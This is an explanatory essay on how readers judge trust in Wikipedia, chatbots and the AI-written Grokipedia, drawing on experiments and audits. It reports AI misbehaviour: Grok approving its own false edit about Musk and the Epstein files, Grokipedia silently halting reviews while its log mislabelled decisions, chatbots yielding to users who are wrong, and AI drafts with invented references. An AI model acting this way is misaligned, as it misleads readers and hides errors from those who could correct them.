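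Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested whether notes that people can read without clicking change which AI answers they trust. Crowd workers saw pairs of answers, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They then judged each pair again with truthful notes on both answers. Depending on the question, the notes showed the supporting passages, linked individual statements to their sources, or pointed out what was missing from an answer. The workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 judgments before seeing the notes and in 165 afterwards.

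That is a much larger change than any of the experiments with plain links produced, but the notes made the choice easy. When the weaker answer had no sources, the note included the words "no traceable origin". A chatbot could offer the same help only if it could reliably detect its own unsupported statements. The sample was also tiny, with 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 judgments.

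Even with such blunt notes, the workers did not favour the better answer in 135 cases. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others saw no need for sources on matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. Łajewska and Balog found that sources mattered most for factual questions, which are also the kind people look up in an encyclopedia.

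## How editorial accountability affects trust, and what an AI-written encyclopedia lacks

Since so few readers open a source, whether an error gets corrected depends on how much those few can change. *Editorial accountability* means the ways people can get someone to justify and correct a published text. Wikipedia offers several, while a chatbot offers very few. The most direct evidence on whether this makes readers believe Wikipedia more is an experiment from 2008.

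### Challenging a claim on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors argue about what belongs on its list of unusual deaths. 404 Media quotes one editor who objected that beach umbrellas spearing people to death was "no longer an unusual or unique occurrence", and another who saw "nothing unusual about hippos killing people".

The editors in these arguments dispute whether a death was unusual, not whether it happened, and they handle that claim much as they would any other. Suppose someone adds a death caused by a beach umbrella and cites a newspaper report. A second editor removes the entry, which Wikipedians call a *revert*, and leaves a short reason. The article's history keeps both versions, with the time and account name for each, so anyone can restore the entry. If the two editors keep undoing each other's work, they are supposed to stop and discuss the disagreement on the article's public *talk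 page*.

When editors disagree about whether a death caused by a hippo is unusual, Wikipedia's sourcing policy has them check whether a reliable source supports that description, rather than debate how often hippos kill people. They then keep the entry, remove it or find a better reference, and their discussion remains available to the next person who objects.

This procedure determines what the article will say, but the result isn't always true. Stubborn editors can outlast people with a better case, and a mistake that nobody notices never reaches the talk page. People who read the article before a correction won't learn of it unless they return to the page or have an account and are watching the page for changes.

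### Correcting a chatbot's answer

Li and Aral found a wrong age range for tetanus boosters in one of Google's AI answers. Readers could not edit the answer, and it had no public history or talk page. Someone who spotted the mistake could do little more than report it to Google.

A chatbot user can also object in the conversation and may get a corrected reply within seconds, much faster than on a talk page, but only that user sees the correction. The next person to ask gets a newly written answer, which may repeat the error, avoid it or contain a different one. The company can retrain the model or change how it searches, but outsiders have no shared record of what was wrong and what changed. People who got the wrong answer don't normally find out that it was wrong.

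If a chatbot took an error from a Wikipedia article, correcting the article can indirectly improve the chatbot's later answers. Its users then benefit from an argument between Wikipedia's editors that they will probably never see.

### Showing readers the edit history

*On Trusting Wikipedia* (2012), a philosophy article, identifies five strategies that people use to assess claims from other sources and argues that Wikipedia frustrates all of them to some degree. The edit history could make up for some of this if readers looked at it.

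In *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008) similarly noticed that five of the six risks in a published list of risks of using Wikipedia concern information readers lack, such as the editors' motives or how much an article has changed, rather than the text itself. They therefore tested what happens when readers see some of that information.

The researchers chose eight Wikipedia articles, including "Volcano", "George W. Bush", "Beeswax" and "Scientology and celebrities". Half were high-quality by Wikipedia's own grading, and half of each group were on controversial topics. To each article they added a panel showing:

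- the percentage of words that anonymous users had contributed
- whether the last editor was anonymous or well established
- how much the text had changed in the past day, month and year
- a graph of edits, discussion and reverts over time

Each article had a reassuring and a worrying version of the panel, while the article itself stayed the same. One version's graph showed early turmoil followed by calm, and the other's was its mirror image.

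On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 127 people gave 433 ratings at 7 cents each. They used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they felt that an article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles. In a follow-up, 126 people rated the articles without a panel.

Compared with no panel, the reassuring panel raised ratings and the worrying one lowered them. Kittur and colleagues' test statistics imply a rise of roughly 0.35 standard deviations and a fall of roughly 0.55. Both effects are several times as large as the effect of adding references to Google's AI answers. So an article's history can matter a lot to readers, and a history full of recent disputes can lower their trust.

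The effect is probably much smaller in everyday reading. Before rating the article, participants had to answer questions about the panel, including how trustworthy they considered the article's last editor, so they could hardly have missed what it showed. The comparison with no panel is also less reliable than the comparison between the two panels, because the people who saw no panel took part in a separate round and first answered different questions, such as how many images or references the article had. The analysis also treats all ratings as independent, although participants in the main experiment gave an average of 3.4 ratings each.

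More worryingly, the panels moved ratings of low-quality and high-quality articles by similar amounts. Kittur and colleagues had constructed the panels to look good or bad, so readers could not use them to tell which articles deserved trust, but were swayed anyway.

A genuine edit history would help readers tell good articles from bad only if stable articles are more accurate. That is plausible for articles that thousands of people read. But an article that nobody reads is also stable, so the graph for a hoax on an obscure topic could show few changes. A good article on a disputed subject could look unreliable because vandals and partisans keep changing it.

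WikiTrust, a browser add-on from the University of California, Santa Cruz, marked how far each word of a Wikipedia article could be trusted. It calculated a reputation for each editor from how long the editor's contributions survived. New or unstable text had an orange background, which turned white once editors with good reputations had revised the page and kept the text. Clicking on a word took the reader to the revision in which it first appeared.

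Critics objected that WikiTrust's scores measured agreement among editors, and that readers would mistake them for a measure of truth. Editors who worked on controversial articles could also get poor reputations just because others kept reverting them. WikiTrust seemed inactive by 2012, and its server was offline by 2017. Kittur and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that research on such scores had not established whether they changed what readers believed.

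Without such tools, readers have to judge an article by what is on the page. In one experiment, the text, references and images mattered most when lay readers judged a Wikipedia article, and all three are visible without opening the edit history.

People who know how Wikipedia works don't necessarily trust it. Flanagin and Metzger found that young people understood what Wikipedia is better than adults did, but were less willing to trust it. The reason is unclear. Some of the people Jung and colleagues interviewed trusted Wikipedia because others can correct it, but the ability of anyone to edit an article is just as good a reason for doubt. People who have heard more about vandalism than corrections may be more likely to see it that way.

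### Why Wikipedia's editors restrict AI text

Wikipedia relies on editors to read the source for any statement they add and to be able to defend the statement. An editor who pastes in a chatbot's text may not have read any sources.

In 2023, Wikipedia's editors still considered a ban on AI too harsh, because LLMs could save volunteers work. Researchers at Princeton University later examined 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 and found that about 5% had been made with AI. Some were harmless, while others promoted businesses or political interests.

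In August 2025 the English Wikipedia adopted a *speedy deletion* rule for LLM-written articles. Editors can now nominate a suspected LLM article for removal without the usual public discussion, which can leave a bad article online for a week. Typical signs are invented references and phrases meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

The editors complained mainly about the work involved. One reviewer of new articles described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and others said that the "lies and fake references" took a long time to fix. A chatbot can produce a page with 20 references in a minute, and checking them can take hours. The Wiki Education Foundation, which supports students who edit Wikipedia, warned that the sources cited in AI text often didn't support what it said.

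The March 2026 ban exempts machine translation from another language's Wikipedia, as well as polishing one's own writing. Translation presumably seems safer because human editors have already worked on the original. To help enforce the ban, a Wikipedia filter has flagged possible AI text since December 2025 and possible AI-sourced citations since September 2026. Another tool warns editors when they paste text that still carries a chatbot's hidden metadata, but it misses text that someone retypes.

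Wikipedia volunteers have also run approved bots since 2002, and one of them, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to fight vandalism. A person has to approve and supervise each bot, so someone is accountable for what it does.

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing AI-written summaries of articles. Some editors objected that AI errors would damage readers' trust in the site, one called the feature a "ghastly idea", and the foundation halted the rollout within the month. The experiments on AI labels don't show whether readers who doubt a labelled summary would also doubt the human-written article below it.

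### Grokipedia's edit record

Grokipedia looks like an encyclopedia, but an LLM writes it. Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI and now SpaceXAI, launched it on October 27, 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it has since grown to more than six million. The company's model, Grok, wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from Wikipedia, some almost word for word. Articles have references, and many carry the line "Fact-checked by Grok".

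Readers can log in, highlight a passage and suggest a change, but they can't edit the article themselves. Grok accepts or rejects each suggestion. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions.

Grok also suggests edits to its own encyclopedia articles. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that Grok had come to make more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

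Some of the rejections look sensible. Grok proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the proposal as "minor interpersonal conflict". Other proposals were bad. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Files released the day before mentioned Musk several times.

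A model that reviews its own suggestions can reject many of them and still miss the errors that matter, because it may hold the same false belief when it writes and when it reviews. Suppose that a share *s* of the errors come from such beliefs and always get through, and that the reviewer catches a share *c* of the rest. Then

$$\text{share of errors missed} = s + (1 - s)(1 - c)$$

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer who shares none of the writer's false beliefs catches 60% of the errors and misses 40%. If half of the errors came from beliefs they shared, the reviewer would miss all of those and 40% of the rest, or 70% in total. Wikipedia's editors share misconceptions too, but a page with many readers is more likely to be read by someone who doesn't hold them.

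In mid-2026, DiResta and Robertson discovered that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). Some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, although Grok had earlier taken a median of about three minutes to review them. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a dull, easily checked fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested this, and their requests were waiting too.

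The researchers then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions made in the previous three months. The queue held 13,002 unresolved suggestions. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the article text. Users had complained on Reddit and X, but xAI had made no announcement.

The log also had errors. A mass rewrite of the encyclopedia in March seems to have removed many of the passages that suggestions were attached to, and the site then relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. Grok had approved ten edits to the page about the actress Prunella Scales in launch week. Nine later appeared as rejected, even though their content seemed to be in the article.

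This is a bad record for a reference work, but still more than a chatbot offers. DiResta and Robertson needed Grokipedia's public log and other people's archived copies of its fixed pages to establish that it had stopped. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether a company has stopped correcting reported errors in its chatbot's answers.

Grokipedia resumed processing edits in September 2026. According to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology report, version 0.3 also redesigned the page of live edits, so readers can again watch changes as they happen. Resuming edits doesn't by itself correct the decisions that the site had mislabelled.

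Grokipedia now has references, a log and, at least in some cases, stated reasons for decisions, but no one outside the company can overrule a decision. If Grok rejects a correction, the reader can resubmit it, but Grok reviews it again. A Wikipedia editor who loses an argument can bring in other people.

The stoppage also affected people who had never visited the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI search and similar systems. That is only 1.4% of Wikipedia's total of about 25 million, but each of those answers could pass on an outdated fact that nobody was able to correct at its source. Wikipedia's editors have ruled Grokipedia out as a source, partly because much of it comes from Wikipedia and citing it would be circular.

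### References on Grokipedia and Wikipedia

The fullest comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, *What did Elon change?* (2025), covers 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the site at launch. It describes an earlier review by Taha Yasseri of the 1,800 most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also had Grokipedia versions. Yasseri found Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia, but thought it "privileges fluency and narrative over attribution". Grokipedia's versions were much longer and had fewer references for their length.

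Length explains how one study can find more references on Grokipedia and another fewer. These invented figures show how:

| Invented article | Words | References | References per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia version | 5,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Grokipedia version | 12,000 | 150 | 12.5 |

Grokipedia has more references per article than Wikipedia but fewer per word. References per word is the more useful measure for a reader who wants to check a particular sentence. Both measures also depend on which articles researchers include. Wikipedia's most-edited pages are probably among its best referenced, and some of the pages Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia had no references beyond a note saying where the text came from.

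Neither measure accounts for whether a reference supports the text. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, looked at passages where Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia and found new material that was misleading, had no reference, or had a reference that didn't support it. The article on the singer Feist, otherwise copied from Wikipedia, had an added line saying that her father died in May 2021, which cited an article from 2017.

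The sources also differ in quality. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes a count by Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator, in which nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. The blacklist is Wikipedia's own, which makes the comparison less neutral than it looks. Wikipedia's editors are bound to do well on a test of whether they follow their own list, and the result will not persuade someone who thinks the list is biased.

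A genuine reference can still lead to someone who made a mistake or made something up. *What did Elon change?* found 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, in Grokipedia, although citations of such sites were only a small part of the total. DiResta, who worked on a research team at Stanford, reports that Grokipedia's original article about her falsely said the team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She traced the statement to a claim by a single online commentator.

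### The argument about bias

Grokipedia's backers say that Wikipedia's openness hasn't made it fair. Musk calls Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda". Fortune (2025) reports that he proposed that Grok read a page, work out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite it. Fortune also cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to write about right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones.

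The backers have a stronger case than Wikipedia's defenders sometimes admit. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a newcomer who disagrees with experienced editors has to argue under rules those editors wrote, using sources they consider reliable. If most of them lean the same way, an open talk page might not help much.

Yasseri accepts in reply that Wikipedia is biased, but argues that people can see and correct its bias, while an LLM's biases come from its training text and are hidden inside the model. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". An opinion piece in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, made much the same complaint about top-down control. A more technical reply to the Manhattan Institute is that a measure of tone can't distinguish unfair negative wording about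 a politician from a description of what the politician did.

The best evidence on whether Grokipedia is more neutral than Wikipedia comes from *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026), which compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 American politicians in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. This was true for only about half of the Democrats.

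Posztos found that ideology explained the difference between the parties. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author seemed. This relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia moves biographies of the most liberal politicians to the left and those of the most conservative to the right, rather than favouring a party. Grokipedia gave no extra help to Republicans whose races attracted money from Musk's political action committee.

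The figures suggest that the stretch is lopsided, though. If both relationships are straight lines, the gap between the sites is

$$G(x) - W(x) = b\,(x - x_0)$$

Here *x* is how conservative the politician is, and *G* and *W* are how conservative the author seems on Grokipedia and on Wikipedia. *b* is the difference in steepness, and *x*₀ is the value of *x* at which *G* and *W* are equal. About half of Democrats' biographies seem more liberal on Grokipedia, which puts *x*₀ near a typical Democrat; nearly all of them would if *x*₀ were at the centre of American politics. Biographies of moderates in both parties and of nearly all Republicans would therefore seem more conservative on Grokipedia, as would the average biography.

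This still doesn't show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral, since the study measures only how they differ from each other. A biography might also seem more conservative just because it describes a conservative politician's beliefs at greater length.

Reviewers have found that Grokipedia does some things better than Wikipedia. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the founder of PolitiFact, found that it added facts and context that Wikipedia often lacks. Adair also thought that a section on criticisms and controversies gave an article about him some balance. But the review is scathing about Grokipedia's errors and style. Grokipedia had two articles about Adair, and one of them confused him with a baseball coach of the same name.

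An article can therefore be fuller or fairer on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, even though Grokipedia is less accountable. A Wikipedia article can also be biased despite having a long, public talk page.

### Whether readers trust Grokipedia

There don't seem to be any experiments on readers' trust in Grokipedia. The comparisons above are of texts, and readers who never compare the two sites may not notice the differences.

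Visitor numbers are a poor measure of how much readers trust Grokipedia. The site got 19 clicks from Google Search in November 2025 and about 3.2 million a month by January 2026, then lost much of its visibility in Google's results in February. Readers' trust in it is unlikely to have changed that fast. DiResta and Robertson report that Grokipedia's own counters show more than 83 million views of its article on Barack Obama since the launch, while Similarweb estimates that the entire site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Automated programs probably account for much of the difference.

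The experiments on labels and references suggest that the same text should seem slightly less credible to readers who notice that AI wrote it, and that its references should partly offset this. "Fact-checked by Grok" might reassure some people and put off others. Readers' opinions of Musk probably matter too, so a small average effect could hide large effects in opposite directions.

A proper test would show people the same set of articles, some accurate and some with planted errors, labeled as coming from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia. Half the participants would also see a real edit record for each page. If the record changed ratings of the accurate and flawed articles equally, as Kittur and colleagues' panels did for good and poor ones, it would be affecting trust without helping readers tell accurate articles from flawed ones.

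## What contradictions do to confidence in either source

Few readers look at an edit record, but anyone can notice that two statements contradict each other, even without knowing the subject. An *inconsistency* is a set of statements that cannot all be true, so at least one must be false, but readers can't tell which from the inconsistency alone.

Readers can come across contradictions in several places. A single chatbot reply may contradict itself, as the flawed answer about meeting a wolf did, or a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time. Two Wikipedia articles may give different dates for the same event, and so may the English and German editions, or this year's and last year's versions of an article. Readers can notice a contradiction within one reply just by reading it. To find one between replies, they have to ask again, and to find one between articles, they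 have to read both and remember the first.

Many differences between replies are harmless. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 20 questions several times and sorted 60 pairs of replies into five types. In one type, the main answers differed. In the other four, the main answer stayed the same but the replies differed in the number of details, the choice of details, their depth or, most often, just the phrasing. Lee and colleagues call all five types inconsistencies, but two replies that give the same answer in different words can both be true.

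### Why a chatbot can answer one question in two ways

An LLM doesn't look up a stored answer. At each step it gives every possible next word a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a word's score, and *T*, the *temperature*, controls how much chance matters. Lee and colleagues report that ChatGPT, asked which country has the highest life expectancy, sometimes answered Japan and sometimes Hong Kong. Suppose these were the only two candidates, each was a single word, and Japan scored one point higher. The model would answer Japan 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always close to zero. A low temperature makes answers more uniform but no more accurate, because if the wrong answer has the higher score, the model will repeat it.

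Besides chance, a chatbot's answer can change because the question is worded slightly differently, a new web search turns up other pages, or the company has replaced the model since the first question. Chatbots also often change their answers when a user objects. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which examined students' ChatGPT logs, includes a reply in which the chatbot apologised and gave "b) Mac" as the correct answer after saying something else earlier. The students often caught such replies and reacted with frustration or a correction. But an apology is weak evidence that the second answer is better, since a chatbot can also give way to a user who is wrong.

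Contradictions within one reply have a related cause. A chatbot usually states its answer before the supporting details. If it happens to start with a wrong "yes", it may go on to give accurate figures that show the answer should have been "no".

### How consistent current models are

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

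The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% when an occasional success was enough, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations. Those consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

Some drop across repeated tries is inevitable, because small error rates add up. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

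The exam is a poor measure of how often a chatbot will change a date or a population figure, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

*CIVI* (2026) tests AI search on civic information, which is closer to what people look up in an encyclopedia. Across three runs of the same 410 questions, a model's best and worst total scores differed by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The individual answers could still vary a lot between runs, because a model can get 300 questions right each time without getting the same 300 right.

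*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) shows that models with similar scores on a single run can differ in consistency. The margins of error for GPT-6-Astra's and GPT-6-Sol's first-run scores overlapped. But on repeated runs of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 every time, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs.

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is presented. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions in 32 versions, varying the phrasing, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. Some models with good overall accuracy got different questions right depending on the version.

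*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found that models chose the same option 75% to 83% of the time when asked the same question in different languages. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the disagreement may have occurred even if they had asked twice in one language.

### Contradictions inside one answer

Kim and colleagues ran a small study in June 2024, before their experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta. They watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and in nine of those the participant submitted the wrong answer. When the first reply was right, participants accepted it in 33 of 34 cases.

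Some participants noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself. In one reply, it said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that both cities had hosted twice. Another participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came before Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant checked the individual facts over three more rounds and got the right answer.

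Participants then revisited the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed only three of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

The main experiment used Theta's replies to hard yes-or-no questions and tested explanations and sources separately. An "explanation" means the supporting details after the yes or no. The table shows how often participants submitted Theta's answer as their own.

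| What Theta's reply contained | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated replies with explanations as much better justified. When these replies had no sources, the ratings were almost the same for right and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7), so participants could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones.

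Sources did better, cutting the adoption of wrong answers by 10 points when added to a bare answer. They also seemed to increase the adoption of right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant effect for right answers alone. All the sources in the study were real and relevant, which readers can't count on with an ordinary chatbot.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, and those who didn't got it 24.2% of the time. When it was wrong and gave none, participants got the right answer 19.5% of the time. These results give no sign that unopened links made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but participants chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

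Kim and colleagues did not plant any contradictions. They read through Theta's replies afterwards and found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves:

- One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- One said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
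- One said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas.

| Wrong answer came with | Replies seen | Participants adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 616 | 73.2% |
| Consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% |
| Inconsistent explanation | 155 | 69.7% |

(These figures combine replies with and without sources.)

Overreliance was 13.6 points lower with inconsistent explanations than with consistent ones (p = 0.002). Participants also rated the inconsistent explanations slightly less well justified (5.13 against 5.59 out of 7), and 19 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself.

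Kim and colleagues also write that overreliance was lower with an inconsistent explanation than with none, but the difference in the table is 3.5 points, which chance could easily produce with only 155 replies. It seems safer to say that a contradiction cancelled the extra trust an explanation would otherwise have earned.

Even the 13.6-point gap is less solid than its p-value suggests. The researchers assigned explanations and sources at random, but only the explanations for three questions, about Brazil, skin and the platypus, contained contradictions. People may have been more sceptical about those topics anyway, and with only three questions, one unusual one could account for much of the result.

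Another problem is that each contradiction gave away the right answer. Someone who reads that lungs are 83% water and skin 64% learns which has more, and can answer correctly without losing any trust in Theta. An explanation that gave two different wrong figures might have made people doubt Theta without helping them answer.

The contradictions were also unusually reliable signs of a wrong answer, since none of the 12 explanations for right answers had one. This probably reflects how Kim and colleagues made the replies. They asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so it had to defend something false and sometimes used true facts to do it. In ordinary use, a chatbot can also contradict a right answer with a wrong detail. The experiment couldn't test whether this leads readers to reject the right answer.

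About 70% of participants still adopted the wrong answer, although the replies were under 180 words. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, and acknowledge that they would be harder to notice in longer or more technical replies.

### Several answers side by side

Chatbots normally show one reply, so users don't see how much the answers vary. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when users do see the variation. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. Participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called "Infomigo". Some passages gave the right answer and others said Germany. The researchers had based the passages on replies from GPT-3.5 in September 2023.

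People who saw conflicting passages considered the AI less capable, by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was similar with two passages and three. One participant wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others were more forgiving because the reasoning in each passage seemed sound.

What people did with the answers is more revealing. Lee and colleagues report how many participants switched to the AI's answer after starting with a different one. Adding up their figures gives this:

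| Passages | Started wrong, AI mostly right | Started right, AI mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 18 of 19 switched (95%) |
| Three passages, one disagreeing | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

When the AI was consistent, nearly everyone followed it, including people who had been right. One contradicting passage made people rely on the AI noticeably less, but it reduced their reliance on right answers as much as on wrong ones. The groups are small, especially the last cell, which has 16 people.

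Lee and colleagues also conclude that contradictions improved comprehension, which they measured with three questions about the passages. I am wary of this conclusion because average scores were similar for consistent and conflicting passages, and the benefit appeared only in a regression that also accounted for how many passages were right.

With two passages, a conflict always means that exactly one is correct, so the regression can't separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of having only one correct passage.

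Three passages didn't improve comprehension, even though they gave people more chances to see the right answer. Many participants seem to have chosen the answer that appeared in most of the passages. One was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Lee and colleagues suggest that people may also have skimmed. They recommend showing two answers unless the model is right more than 90% of the time.

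In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people ten GPT-4 answers at once. Nineteen people at a university, nearly all of them graduate students, each considered one question in three ways: with one answer, with ten, and with ten in which colours marked the similarities. Trust did not differ significantly between the three.

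This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because nineteen people are too few to detect a modest effect and the ten answers didn't always conflict. The main answer to whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn stayed the same, and one participant said that after seeing it repeated they "wouldn't even check Google". The answers to a logic puzzle varied, and another participant concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". If agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it, average trust may hardly change.

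Differing answers also impressed some people. One participant, who had asked who invented the light bulb, took the variety as a sign that the model knew a lot, whether or not all the facts were true.

A chatbot can also deliberately present conflicting explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), people checking claims relied too heavily on an LLM's explanations when these were wrong. Showing them an argument for each claim and an argument against it reduced this overreliance, but they did not do significantly better than with a search engine.

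### What agreement is worth

How much should a second answer change a reader's mind? Suppose that a chatbot is right 80% of the time and that each question has four equally likely wrong answers, so each wrong answer comes up 5% of the time. If two answers are independent, both are right with probability 0.8², or 0.64. They give the same wrong answer with probability 4 × 0.05², or 0.01. When they match, then,

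$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.01} = \frac{0.64}{0.65} \approx 98\%$$

The two answers differ the remaining 35% of the time. The first is right and the second wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so

$$P(\text{first right} \mid \text{differ}) = \frac{0.16}{0.35} \approx 46\%$$

The same goes for the second answer. Both are wrong in the remaining 9% or so of these cases. A reader who was 80% confident in a chatbot's first answer should therefore be only 46% confident in it after the chatbot gives a different one.

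The 98% depends on independence, though. If the chatbot makes the same mistake every time, a matching answer adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time the second answer merely repeats the first, and that otherwise it is independent:

| Second answer | Answers match | Matching answer is right | If they differ, each is right |
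|---|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 65% | 98% | 46% |
| Repeats the first half the time | 82.5% | 87% | 46% |
| Always repeats the first | 100% | 80% | Never happens |

If the second source sometimes repeats the first, agreement between them is less informative, but disagreement is as informative as it would be between independent sources, because it can only occur when the second source didn't repeat the first.

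Matching answers can even be more likely wrong than right. In the logic puzzle that Swoopes and colleagues used, Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, while Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers shown in the paper start by naming Keira, and two of those eight then contradict themselves by stating that Clarissa has one. If a model names Keira 80% of the time and Clarissa 20%, two answers match 68% of the time but are both right only 4% of the time, so matching answers are right only 6% of the time.

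Lee and colleagues' participants had a similar problem. If the 80% chatbot gave three independent answers, a two-to-one majority would be right about 93% of the time, so following it would be sensible. But participants had no way of knowing that the passages that agreed were paraphrases of one another, or that the researchers had made the majority wrong as often as right.

When a chatbot's answer matches Wikipedia, the match may not be independent confirmation, since the chatbot may have got the fact from Wikipedia. Two Wikipedia articles that agree may also share a source.

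### Contradictions in Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. Its system, CLAIRE, takes a single fact, searches the rest of Wikipedia for related passages and uses an LLM to judge whether any conflict with it. The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 copy of the encyclopedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions.

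That is 3.3% of the facts, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true share is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions. This share isn't an error rate, because a fact that contradicts another may be the correct one, and an error that every article repeats doesn't count as a contradiction.

For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the French title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. Someone who reads only the table would have no reason to doubt the date.

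In a separate set of 331 contradictions from important articles, 55% involved numbers, and many of these were off by just one, often in a date. Another 18% were logical contradictions, and 11% came from different definitions of the same term. A one-year difference matters only to some readers, so a count of contradictions is a poor measure of how much they should lower trust.

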